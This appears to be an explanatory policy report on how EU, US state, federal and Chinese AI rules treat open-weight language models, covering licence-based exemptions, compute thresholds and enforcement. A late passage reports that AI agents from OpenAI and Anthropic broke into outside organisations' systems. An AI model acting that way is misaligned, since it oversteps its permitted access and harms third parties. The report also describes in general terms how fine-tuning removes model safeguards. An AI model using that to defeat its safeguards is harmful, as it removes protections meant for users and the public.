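# How AI laws and export rules treat open-weight models

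## What open-weight models are and how a law can cover or miss them

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and change. Many of the strong language models released in 2026 are open-weight, including the Chinese Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek series and the French Mistral Large 4. Others, such as Anthropic's Claude models, stay on their developers' computers, and customers can use them only through an online service. The EU, the United States and China have all written AI laws or export rules in the past few years, but these differ in how they treat open-weight and closed models. Some explicitly exempt open-weight models from certain duties. Others treat all models alike, or apply only above a size that few open-weight models reach. The differences matter most for rules meant to slow development of the strongest AI, because a rule that stops one group of developers may leave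 another free to continue.

### Weights, training compute and kinds of access

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively short program that applies them to a user's input. During training, the developer adjusts the weights using trillions of words of text until the model predicts text well, then stores them in a file. DeepSeek (2026) lists 1.6 trillion weights for the larger version of its V4 model, of which 49 billion are active for each token (a word or part of a word). Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

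Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active weight per token of training text. A model with 100 billion active weights and 50 trillion tokens of text would therefore need about 6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 operations. Lawmakers like this measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas dangerous abilities show up only in testing. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time, but several laws define it as a model whose training compute exceeds a set amount.

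The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts models into seven levels of access, from those that nobody outside the company can use to those that come with all their data and code. Three groups matter for the law:

- A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights. Customers get API access: their software sends requests to the developer's servers and receives the output. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, gives Claude and GPT as examples.
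- An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence says about use. Kimi K3 is one. Moonshot AI allows people to use, modify and resell it, but a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months must reach a separate agreement before using it commercially.
- An open-source model is an open-weight model whose licence also allows free use, modification and redistribution. DeepSeek V4 qualifies, since it comes under the MIT licence, a short permissive text long familiar from software. DeepSeek also sells API access to the same model, so one company can be both a publisher of weights and a provider of a service.

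Many specialists use "open source" more strictly. Lambert reserves the term for models released with their training data and code, a standard that hardly any leading release meets. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the software definition. The EU's AI Act uses a test based on the licence instead. According to Osborne's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025), the Act's recitals describe a free and open-source licence as one that lets users freely access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A revenue clause like Moonshot's can therefore determine whether a model gets a legal benefit, even though anyone can download it.

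### What changes once the weights are public

The developer of a closed model can withdraw it after release. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the old one. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month and which the company has no way to withdraw. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which deters casual users but doesn't affect copies that people have already saved. Some releases never depended on a central site. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral released over BitTorrent, a network in which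 users pass files directly to one another.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it also can no longer see what people do with copies they run on their own machines. A company that offers a model through an API can check who its customers are, watch for abuse and close accounts. People who download an open-weight model can leave out any filter that came with it, and they decide for themselves whether to install a corrected version.

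Users can also modify an open-weight model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model a little further on a small set of examples. This can stop it from refusing harmful requests. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Even methods that aim to erase dangerous knowledge have proved fragile. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the Beijing-based group Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, cites research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods. A skilled team can remove the safeguards once and republish the model, so ordinary users don't have to do it themselves.

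Developers still have two kinds of control before they release a model's weights. They can filter hazardous material out of the training data, which leaves less for an attacker to recover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a finding that this filtering resists harmful fine-tuning ten times better than defences added after training. Developers can also widen access in steps. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners, then opened an API, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

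A regulator that cannot recall a large model's weights can still find the companies that host it. Even the compressed version of Mistral Large 4 needs four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 data-centre chips (Stanciuc 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), so most people who use a model of that size will rent access from a host. Such hosts can appear quickly. For example, when Moonshot published Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, Willison found seven providers already offering it on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access.

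The same properties also bring benefits. Researchers can study the internal workings of an open-weight model, a hospital can run it without sending patient records to anyone, and speakers of small languages can adapt it without waiting for a large company to do so. Lawmakers who write exemptions usually cite benefits like these.

### Where a rule can apply

A rule can apply to training a model, releasing it, offering it as a service, exporting it or using it as a customer. In an invented example, a company in country A trains a model called Larch with 3 × 10^25 operations, publishes the weights under an open-source licence and also sells API access. A cloud company in country B hosts Larch for paying customers, and a bank in B runs its own private copy.

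| Point | What a rule might require | Whom it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A licence or notice before a large training run | The developer, if A makes the rule | The developer, if B makes the rule; anyone who later fine-tunes Larch with little compute |
| Release | Safety tests before the weights go out | The developer, under A's law, and on paper under B's if B counts a free download as supply to its market | Copies already in circulation |
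| Service | Monitoring, incident reports, power to suspend users | The developer's own API and the cloud company | The bank's private copy |
| Export | A licence before weights leave A | A private transfer of weights to a foreign partner | Public posting, if A's law leaves published material alone |
| Use | A ban or conditions for customers | The bank and the cloud company, if B makes the rule | Users outside B; the developer, who bears no duty |

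Once an open-weight model is released, a duty on its developer can no longer change what everyone receives. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* lists options for regulating release, including mandatory staged release and government approval of the model's licence before publication. The EU's AI Act also applies at release, since it binds whoever places a model on the EU market, "whether for payment or free of charge", wherever the company is based.

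China's filing procedure applies at the service stage. Authorities assess a public generative AI service and add it to an official list before it launches. A developer that only publishes weights offers no such service, but a host that builds a public chatbot on those weights does.

US export law generally does not control published material, meaning material that the public can obtain and pass on without restriction. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes how the Biden administration's January 2025 rule on model weights covered certain closed weights but left out published ones. Under such a rule, Larch's developer would need permission to send the file to one foreign partner but could publish it worldwide without permission. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the January 2025 rule and not enforce it.

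Governments turn to rules on use when they cannot regulate the developer. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes the reaction in July 2026 to reports that the United States might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models. It warns that the United States could also come to control the open models that other countries rely on as a fallback. According to Mozilla, the US government had debated a ban and decided against it by September.

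### Four outcomes that look alike

To say that a law "does not apply" to open-weight models can mean several things, and each calls for a different remedy.

A law may exempt open-weight or open-source models from a duty that applies to other models, and covering them then requires changing the law's wording. The EU's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, exempts open-source models from some documentation duties. The exemption excludes models the Act classes as a systemic risk, a class that starts at 10^25 operations. The voluntary US framework for testing frontier models before release also left out open-weight models when officials presented it in August 2026. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials were considering extending the framework to them.

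A law can also cover open models without naming them. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) argues that such duties, and duties to monitor use, burden open developers more because they cannot see or control what happens downstream. The same rule can therefore be harder to meet for Larch than for an equally capable closed model. A law that requires developers to be able to shut down their models in effect forbids open release.

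A law can miss open-weight models if its compute threshold is too high. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, has no open-weight exemption, but *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that it misses most open-weight models because its threshold is 10^26 training operations. Larch falls below that threshold, so the law would not cover it even if its developer were in California. The law could cover more open-weight models without being amended if developers train them with more compute.

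Finally, a law may cover a model and still fail in practice. Lawmakers can claim authority over foreign developers, but a company with no staff, assets or sales in the country has little to fear from a fine. An order issued after release may not reach copies that people have already downloaded. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues for banning dangerous open models that fail a safety review, but quotes the common objection that a US ban would bind only law-abiding American companies and researchers. A ban would not stop determined users, but most hosts are law-abiding companies, and if they stopped offering a model that needs a rack of data-centre chips, a large share of its use would end. How far enforcement fails therefore depends on the model's size.

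### Brakes and substitution

A brake is any rule that slows or stops the training, release or use of frontier models, such as a licence requirement, a pause, or an order to withdraw a model from customers. Substitution is a shift of use or development from developers that a brake binds to developers that it does not. The term covers three different shifts, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

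If a government takes a closed model off the market, the model's customers may switch to Larch the same week. Users already choose open models for reasons other than strength. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) attributes the appeal of DeepSeek's early 2025 models to their being free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many tasks. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese open-model developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face, slightly ahead of American ones at 15.8%. These figures show that switching is easy, but not how much of it a brake would cause, because they record a shift among open models with no brake in place and downloads are a poor measure of use. Switching would undermine a brake meant to prevent misuse if the open model is capable enough to do the harm. It would do much less to undermine a brake meant to slow the growth of capabilities,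 because it does not make the best available model any better.

Developers can open their weights to gain an exemption. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, work out when this pays. In their model a developer picks a degree of openness ω between 0 and 1, and the regulator treats anything at or above a threshold θ as open source. The developer's payoff is

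U(ω) = (εω + δ(1 − ω)) · r − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p · 1[ω < θ]

Here r is the revenue from the finished product, δ is the share of it that the developer can bargain for by keeping the model closed, and ε is the value of the reputation it earns by opening the model. Releasing a model of performance α₀ openly costs α₀ω. Hosting costs cα₁(1 − ω), where α₁ is the performance after another firm has fine-tuned the model. The last term, p, is the cost of regulation, which applies only to models below the threshold θ. V(ω) is everything except that term. A developer that would otherwise choose some lower openness ω₀ moves up to the threshold only if p > V(ω₀) − V(θ), meaning that the cost of regulation exceeds the value the developer would lose by moving.

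Qiu and colleagues find that developers generally prefer to stay closed as the performance of the base model rises, which suggests that an exemption for open models would first tempt the makers of weaker ones. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) expect firms to find ways to fit the AI Act's exemptions while defeating their purpose, but they concede that there was little record of this so far. The estimates they cite put the cost of compliance at up to €400,000, while a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so no company would give one away just to avoid complying. A rule that barred the sale of closed models but exempted open ones would create a much stronger incentive to release, because it would wipe out the revenue that makes staying closed worthwhile. The developer might then publish the very model that the rule was meant to hold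 back, and nobody could undo the release.

Leadership in development can pass to open developers. This is the movement that would defeat a brake on capabilities, but it is much harder than the other two because an open developer would have to train models stronger than any the slowed labs had built. Mozilla estimates that open models lag closed ones by about four months, but matching existing models is easier than surpassing them. Open developers may also be catching up partly through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A brake that kept new closed models from the public would also keep their outputs from open developers, who might then slow down even if the brake didn't apply to them.

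## The EU AI Act's open-source exemptions

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source developers from some documentation duties unless their models reach the level that the Act treats as a systemic risk. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts apply from different dates. It regulates both AI models and AI systems, which are products built around models, such as chatbots or tools that rank job applicants. Models and systems have separate open-source exemptions, and a developer that only publishes weights needs the one for models.

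### AI systems: Article 2(12)

Article 2(12), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems under free and open-source licences from the Act, with three exceptions. The Act still covers high-risk systems, which include tools for screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. It also covers systems that fall under Article 5, which bans certain practices, or Article 50, which sets transparency rules. Article 50 requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines, and generators of synthetic images or text to mark their output in a machine-readable way.

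The exemption covers little. An open-source spam filter would qualify, but the Act places hardly any duties on spam filters even when they are proprietary. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exception surprisingly limited, and inno3's *Open Source and AI* describes the exclusion as largely formal. Osborne also lists Article 25(4) among the open-source exemptions. Under that article, people who publish open-source components do not need a written agreement with each manufacturer that builds those components into a high-risk system, but this exemption does not extend to general-purpose models.

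The digital omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that took effect in 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The high-risk rules therefore won't apply to an open-source hiring tool for another year. The omnibus also banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual imagery or child sexual abuse material, with effect from 2 December 2026. The open-source exemption in Article 2(12) does not cover prohibited systems, so the ban applies even to tools published under an open-source licence.

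### General-purpose models: Articles 53(2) and 54(6)

A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. As a rough test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 operations to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model with about one billion weights and a large training set reaches that figure. A large model that can only transcribe speech is an exception and does not count. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

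The duties for these models have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers that put a model on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The table shows what an open-source licence changes.

| Duty | Closed model, or open-weight model under a restrictive licence | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities, Article 53(1)(a) | Yes | No | Yes |
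| Information for companies that build on the model, Article 53(1)(b) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for developers based elsewhere, Article 54 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notice to the Commission, Article 52 | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity, Article 55 | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

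The technical documentation describes how the developer trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. The developer has to keep it up to date and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. The information for other companies is meant to help them meet their own duties. For example, a firm that builds a tutoring app on the model needs to know the model's limits.

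The copyright policy and the training summary are still required because publishing weights reveals little about the training data. Under the policy, the provider must honor rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining under EU copyright law. The summary must follow a template from the AI Office.

Suppose a company outside the EU trains a model with 2 × 10^24 operations and publishes it under an open-source licence. The company must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If it added a licence clause requiring large customers to pay, it would also have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, and appoint a representative in the EU, even though anyone could still download the same file.

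The omnibus left this exemption alone. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, current to 27 July 2026, carries no amendment.

### Where the exemption ends

An open-source model loses the exemption if it becomes a general-purpose model with systemic risk, meaning its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a threshold the European Commission can adjust. *Recital 104* of the Act explains that a transparent model with an open-source licence may still present a systemic risk, and that its openness is not enough to excuse the developer.

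The cumulative count of operations includes the main training run, fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic training data, unless that data is publicly accessible. If a developer uses 8 × 10^24 operations for the main training run, 1.5 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data, and 10^24 for fine-tuning, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is over the threshold even though the main training run alone is below it.

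The rules are more lenient on distillation. A developer that trains a model on a stronger model's outputs must count the compute used to generate those outputs, if the outputs are private, but not the compute used to train the stronger model. A distilled open model can therefore gain abilities from a model far above the compute threshold while remaining below the threshold itself.

The Commission can also designate individual models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as systemic risks if it finds that they match the leading models in ability or influence. It can act on its own initiative or after its scientific panel raises an alert. The Act's criteria include the number of weights, benchmark results and the number of users. The extra duties start when the developer learns of the decision, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

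A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Since companies allocate computing power well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins, and the estimate must be accurate to within 30%. The developer of an open-weight model may therefore have to give notice months before it publishes anything.

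The developer can argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. It bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe, but it will consider evidence that the model is weaker than the most advanced ones, a standard that rises as the field advances. This could help open developers that trail the leading labs. For example, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations might be well behind the frontier by the time its weights are released. If the Commission agreed, the developer would regain the open-source exemption.

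### Which duties survive release

Developers of models with systemic risk have four further duties under Article 55, which the European Commission summarises in its published answers about the guidelines. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave); assess and mitigate systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. These duties apply in full to open-source models. Under the guidelines, risk assessment and mitigation should continue throughout a model's life, from the start of the main training run to its use by the public.

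The developer of an open-weight model has its own copy of the weights, so it can run new tests years after release or measure how much fine-tuning it takes to remove the safeguards. Neither the developer nor anyone else can examine every version that other people have made.

Mitigation is much harder because corrected versions and new filters do not reach copies people already have. The duty therefore applies mainly to what the developer does before release, including deciding whether to publish at all.

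Incident reporting still works in part. The developer of an open-weight model can report the incidents it hears about, but it learns of those involving private copies only from users, hosting companies or the press. Before publication, the developer needs cybersecurity to stop a thief from releasing the weights before safety tests are finished. After publication, the weights are no longer secret, but the developer still has to secure the servers behind its own API.

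### The licence test

To qualify for the exemption, a licence has to let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model freely. If any one of these rights is missing, the exemption does not apply. The guidelines flesh out each right:

- Access means that anyone interested can obtain the model without paying. The developer may verify users for security reasons, but may not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.
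- Use has to be free of charge and open to any purpose. The licence can still demand attribution, and it can require people who pass on the model to do so under the same terms.
- Anyone may alter the model and redistribute either the original or the altered version.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence is disqualified if, for example, it limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, bans redistribution, or requires extra permission above a certain number of monthly users. The Commission allows restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided they are proportionate and do not single out particular groups. A developer could therefore keep the exemption while forbidding the use of its model to build weapons.

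The MIT licence, which covers DeepSeek V4, meets the exemption's licence requirements. It lets anyone use, copy, modify, distribute and sell the material, provided they keep the copyright notice and licence text. Its liability disclaimer does not restrict any of the required rights. The exemption still does not apply to an MIT-licensed model with systemic risk.

Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 does not qualify for the open-source exemptions because the guidelines disqualify licences that require a separate commercial licence. Kimi K3's revenue clause requires one for users who earn above a set amount, and this rules the licence out even though most users will never earn that much.

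The Commission considers how the developer makes money as well as the licence. A developer loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use, requires users to buy support to get the model, or offers the model only on its own website and charges for access or shows advertising there. Collecting users' personal data in exchange for access also counts as payment, unless the data is used only for the model's security. Developers may sell optional services, including premium versions with extra features. DeepSeek can therefore sell API access to V4 without failing this test, because anyone can download and run the weights without paying. The Commission disregards payments between microenterprises, the smallest class of company in EU law.

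Finally, the developer must publish the weights, the model's architecture and information on its use. The usage information must cover at least the kinds of input and output the model handles, what it can and cannot do, and the technical means for building it into a product. The developer can keep the training data and code secret.

### People who modify a model

Someone who fine-tunes an open model and publishes the result takes on the duties of having made a new model only if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the European Commission. As a rough guide, the Commission considers whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

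For Larch, the invented model with 3 × 10^25 training operations, that would take more than 10^25 operations, which is also the systemic-risk threshold. If the person making the change cannot find or estimate the original figure, the guidelines instead set the cutoff at a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications reach these levels today.

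Anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model enough to count as a provider must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties. The documentation, copyright and training-data duties cover only the modification, so the modifier does not have to reconstruct how the original developer trained the model.

This arrangement protects ordinary developers who adapt a model to a new language or task. It also does not cover people who remove safeguards, since fine-tuning a model to answer harmful requests takes a tiny fraction of its training compute. The Commission could still argue that such a change significantly alters the systemic risk, because the one-third figure is only indicative. But its published answers say modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", so a volunteer who posts an altered copy of Larch would have little reason to expect the Commission to act.

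### Developers outside the EU and licences that exclude it

A developer in Beijing or San Francisco comes under the Act when it supplies a model to the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. Uploading the weights to a public repository that people in the EU can download from is enough. The developer, not the repository, is then the "provider" that must meet the Act's duties. The open-source exemption also spares a company without an EU office from having to appoint a representative there. Moonshot would need a representative for Kimi K3.

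A developer can try to avoid the Act's obligations by excluding the EU in its licence. Under the guidelines, this works if the developer has ruled out distribution and use of the model on the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside products meant for that market. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, that company becomes the provider of the model.

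The transfer can leave the duties with someone who can't easily perform them. Suppose Larch's licence excludes the EU, but a Canadian firm sells a translation service there that runs on Larch. The firm would have to provide a summary of training data it has never seen. Since Larch was trained with more than 10^25 operations, the firm would also have to assess the systemic risks of a model it did not train. A bank that put its own Larch-based system into service in the EU would be in a similar position.

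Meta has used a narrower exclusion. Under its acceptable-use policy for Llama 4, an open-weight family released in April 2025, Meta does not license the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. All the released Llama 4 models are multimodal. Meta applied a similar clause to the image-capable Llama 3.2 models in 2024. Both policies exempt end users of products that contain the models, so an American company can build Llama 4 into an app and offer it to Europeans.

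That exception probably prevents the clause from shifting Meta's duties to others. To shift them, the guidelines require a developer to exclude the EU market, including products sold there, but Meta's clause excludes European licensees and allows such products. On that reading, Meta remains the provider. Llama 4 would not get the open-source exemption either, because its license has a geographic restriction and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta. Because Llama 4 came out before August 2025, Meta has until August 2027 to meet its duties under the Act. But if an American company bases a product on a model whose developer has fully excluded the EU, that company will bear the duties.

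These clauses determine who has permission to use the weights and who is accountable to the Commission, but none of them keeps the weights out of Europe. A person in the EU who ignores the licence can still run them.

### The Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The copyright chapter applies to open-source models that qualify for the exemption, but the transparency chapter does not. Under the copyright chapter, developers of closed models prohibit infringing uses in their terms, while open-source developers can instead warn against such uses in their documentation, so that their licences remain open.

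The Code's safety and security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk. Developers that follow it must choose safeguards that can withstand attacks such as harmful fine-tuning, taking into account how they plan to release the model. This standard is hard to meet for open weights, because a little fine-tuning can undo most safeguards. Developers must also decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before releasing the model. The security commitments, by contrast, end when the developer makes the weights publicly available, and they do not apply to a model weaker than one already available for download.

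The first list of signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from August 2025, included several companies that publish open-weight models, such as Mistral, IBM, Aleph Alpha and Pleias. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which release some open models alongside their closed ones, also signed. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer of open-weight models was on the list.

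Developers that sign the Code receive lighter supervision. The European Commission focuses on whether they keep their commitments and may reduce their fines accordingly. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act and explain how they do so, for example by comparing their measures with the Code's. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

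The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

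The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler, reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It approached developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions. Open-source developers must publish that summary too, so some of the recipients may release open-weight models, but the Commission did not name the companies.

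The known investigations concern closed labs. In October, Euronews (2026) reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had broken into the systems of outside organisations. Constantin (2026) notes in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model comes to market. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had sent both companies further questions by late November. As of early December 2026, the Commission had announced no measure against any developer over an open-weight release.

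EU bodies have nevertheless begun to examine open models. The Commission's Joint Research Centre is testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is testing a couple of them too. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Centre runs the models on its own secure computers and has not asked the Chinese developers for special access. The tests are research and do not focus mainly on safety, but they show that the EU can study an open model without its developer's cooperation.

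Acting on the results would be harder. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying in September that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. If the Commission recalled a closed model, its developer could cut off every customer in the EU the same day. Larch's developer could close its API and delete its upload, but the Canadian firm and the bank would still have their copies. A recall order is directed at the model's provider, which would not normally be either of them. So although the Act puts the same duties on providers of open and closed models above 10^25 operations, its strongest sanction works much better on closed ones.

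### Arguments over the exemptions

The Act justifies the exemptions on the grounds that open-source models support research and economic growth and are already transparent. For example, a company can download Alder and test how it handles Portuguese. Critics can object that weights do not show how a developer trained a model or what its safety tests found, which the technical documentation would cover. A small firm may not have the skill or money to repeat those tests. The guidelines partly address this objection by requiring exempt developers to publish their models' capabilities and limitations, though in much less detail than the documentation would provide.

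Other critics think the exemptions offer too little. Orrick's and inno3's complaint about systems also applies to models, since an open-source developer still has two of the five basic duties, and all five if its model is classified as posing systemic risk. Even a copyright policy is a burden for a volunteer project with no lawyers. The Act's defenders can point out that such projects rarely train models using anywhere near 10^25 operations, and that an open licence does not help people harmed by a dangerous model. The copyright duties protect authors and artists, who have the same interest in how a developer uses their work whether or not the developer charges for the model.

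The exemption lifts only the duties to document a model and appoint a representative. The duties that address dangerous capabilities depend on systemic risk, whatever the licence. This weakens another criticism of the licence test, that it has little to do with danger. DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 are equally impossible to withdraw, and the revenue clause in one of their licences would not deter a criminal. The exemption's narrow scope also limits the gaming that Yew and colleagues expect, because a company that opens its weights to qualify avoids some paperwork but must still meet any safety duties that apply.

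Waiving the requirement to appoint an authorised representative is harder to defend because it leaves the EU without a local contact for foreign open-source developers, which are already difficult to reach. However, the requirement still applies to models with systemic risk, and authorities can at least examine the weights of smaller models directly.

An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, warns that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. Open weights make part of this easier, because a regulator can repeat the tests and count the weights. But the regulator can't determine from the weights how much text the model was trained on or how many operations were used for synthetic data, so it still depends largely on the developer's figures to tell whether a model has crossed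 the 10^25 threshold.

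## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed laws on frontier AI, and none of them exempts open-weight models. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect partly in January 2027 and partly in January 2028. All three cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They mostly require developers to publish and report information. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, that the legislature had passed.

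### SB 1047 and the problem of modified copies

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut it down. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

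Much of the public argument concerned the shutdown duty, which opponents called a kill switch. The final text defined a full shutdown as stopping the training run and all copies "controlled by a developer", which left out copies that other people had downloaded. If the duty had covered those copies too, developers could not have published their models' weights. A California State Assembly committee analysis interpreted the duty the same way as the final text, and Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* lists the scope of the kill switch among the four most significant subjects of false claims about the bill. A separate duty might still have affected people who hosted open models, because cloud companies would have had to be able to cut off any customer that used enough computing power to train a covered model, including the machines on which that customer ran models.

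Modified copies were a harder problem for open developers. The bill required them to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its "derivatives" from causing critical harm. Derivatives included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies that someone had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations. Only someone who exceeded that amount and spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning became the developer of a new model and took over the duties. The May 2024 version did not transfer the duties in this way, so, according to Brookings, someone could alter another company's model indefinitely without becoming liable. On one reading, the awkward final wording left out fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million, but it plainly required developers to test for the risks of later modification, including the removal of safeguards.

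Reasonable care did not require a developer to guarantee that its model would cause no harm. A court would have compared the developer's precautions with those of companies that had similar models, and the bill excluded harms that the developer's release had not caused or materially enabled. But open developers already knew that cheap fine-tuning could remove their safeguards, so for a model with dangerous abilities, reasonable care might have meant removing hazardous material from the training data or keeping the weights private. A closed lab could have met the same duty with filters and account bans.

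In a letter of 8 August, Mozilla (2024), the research group EleutherAI and Hugging Face endorsed the bill's goals but asked for changes so that it would not "harm the open-source community". According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Meta, then the leading American publisher of open-weight models, wrote that the bill would deter innovation in California. Google also opposed the bill, though it kept its strongest models closed, so concern for open models can't explain all of the opposition. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, supported the bill.

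In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and size, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security". He did not mention open source, but his objection would support rules for more open-weight models, since many of them fall below the size threshold. Yet the law he signed a year later kept the threshold of 10^26 operations.

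### Which models and developers SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. If a company spends 7 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the law applies because the total is 1.1 × 10^26, even though each stage alone is below the threshold. No publicly known model had exceeded the threshold when the legislature passed SB 1047, but the largest models have since done so.

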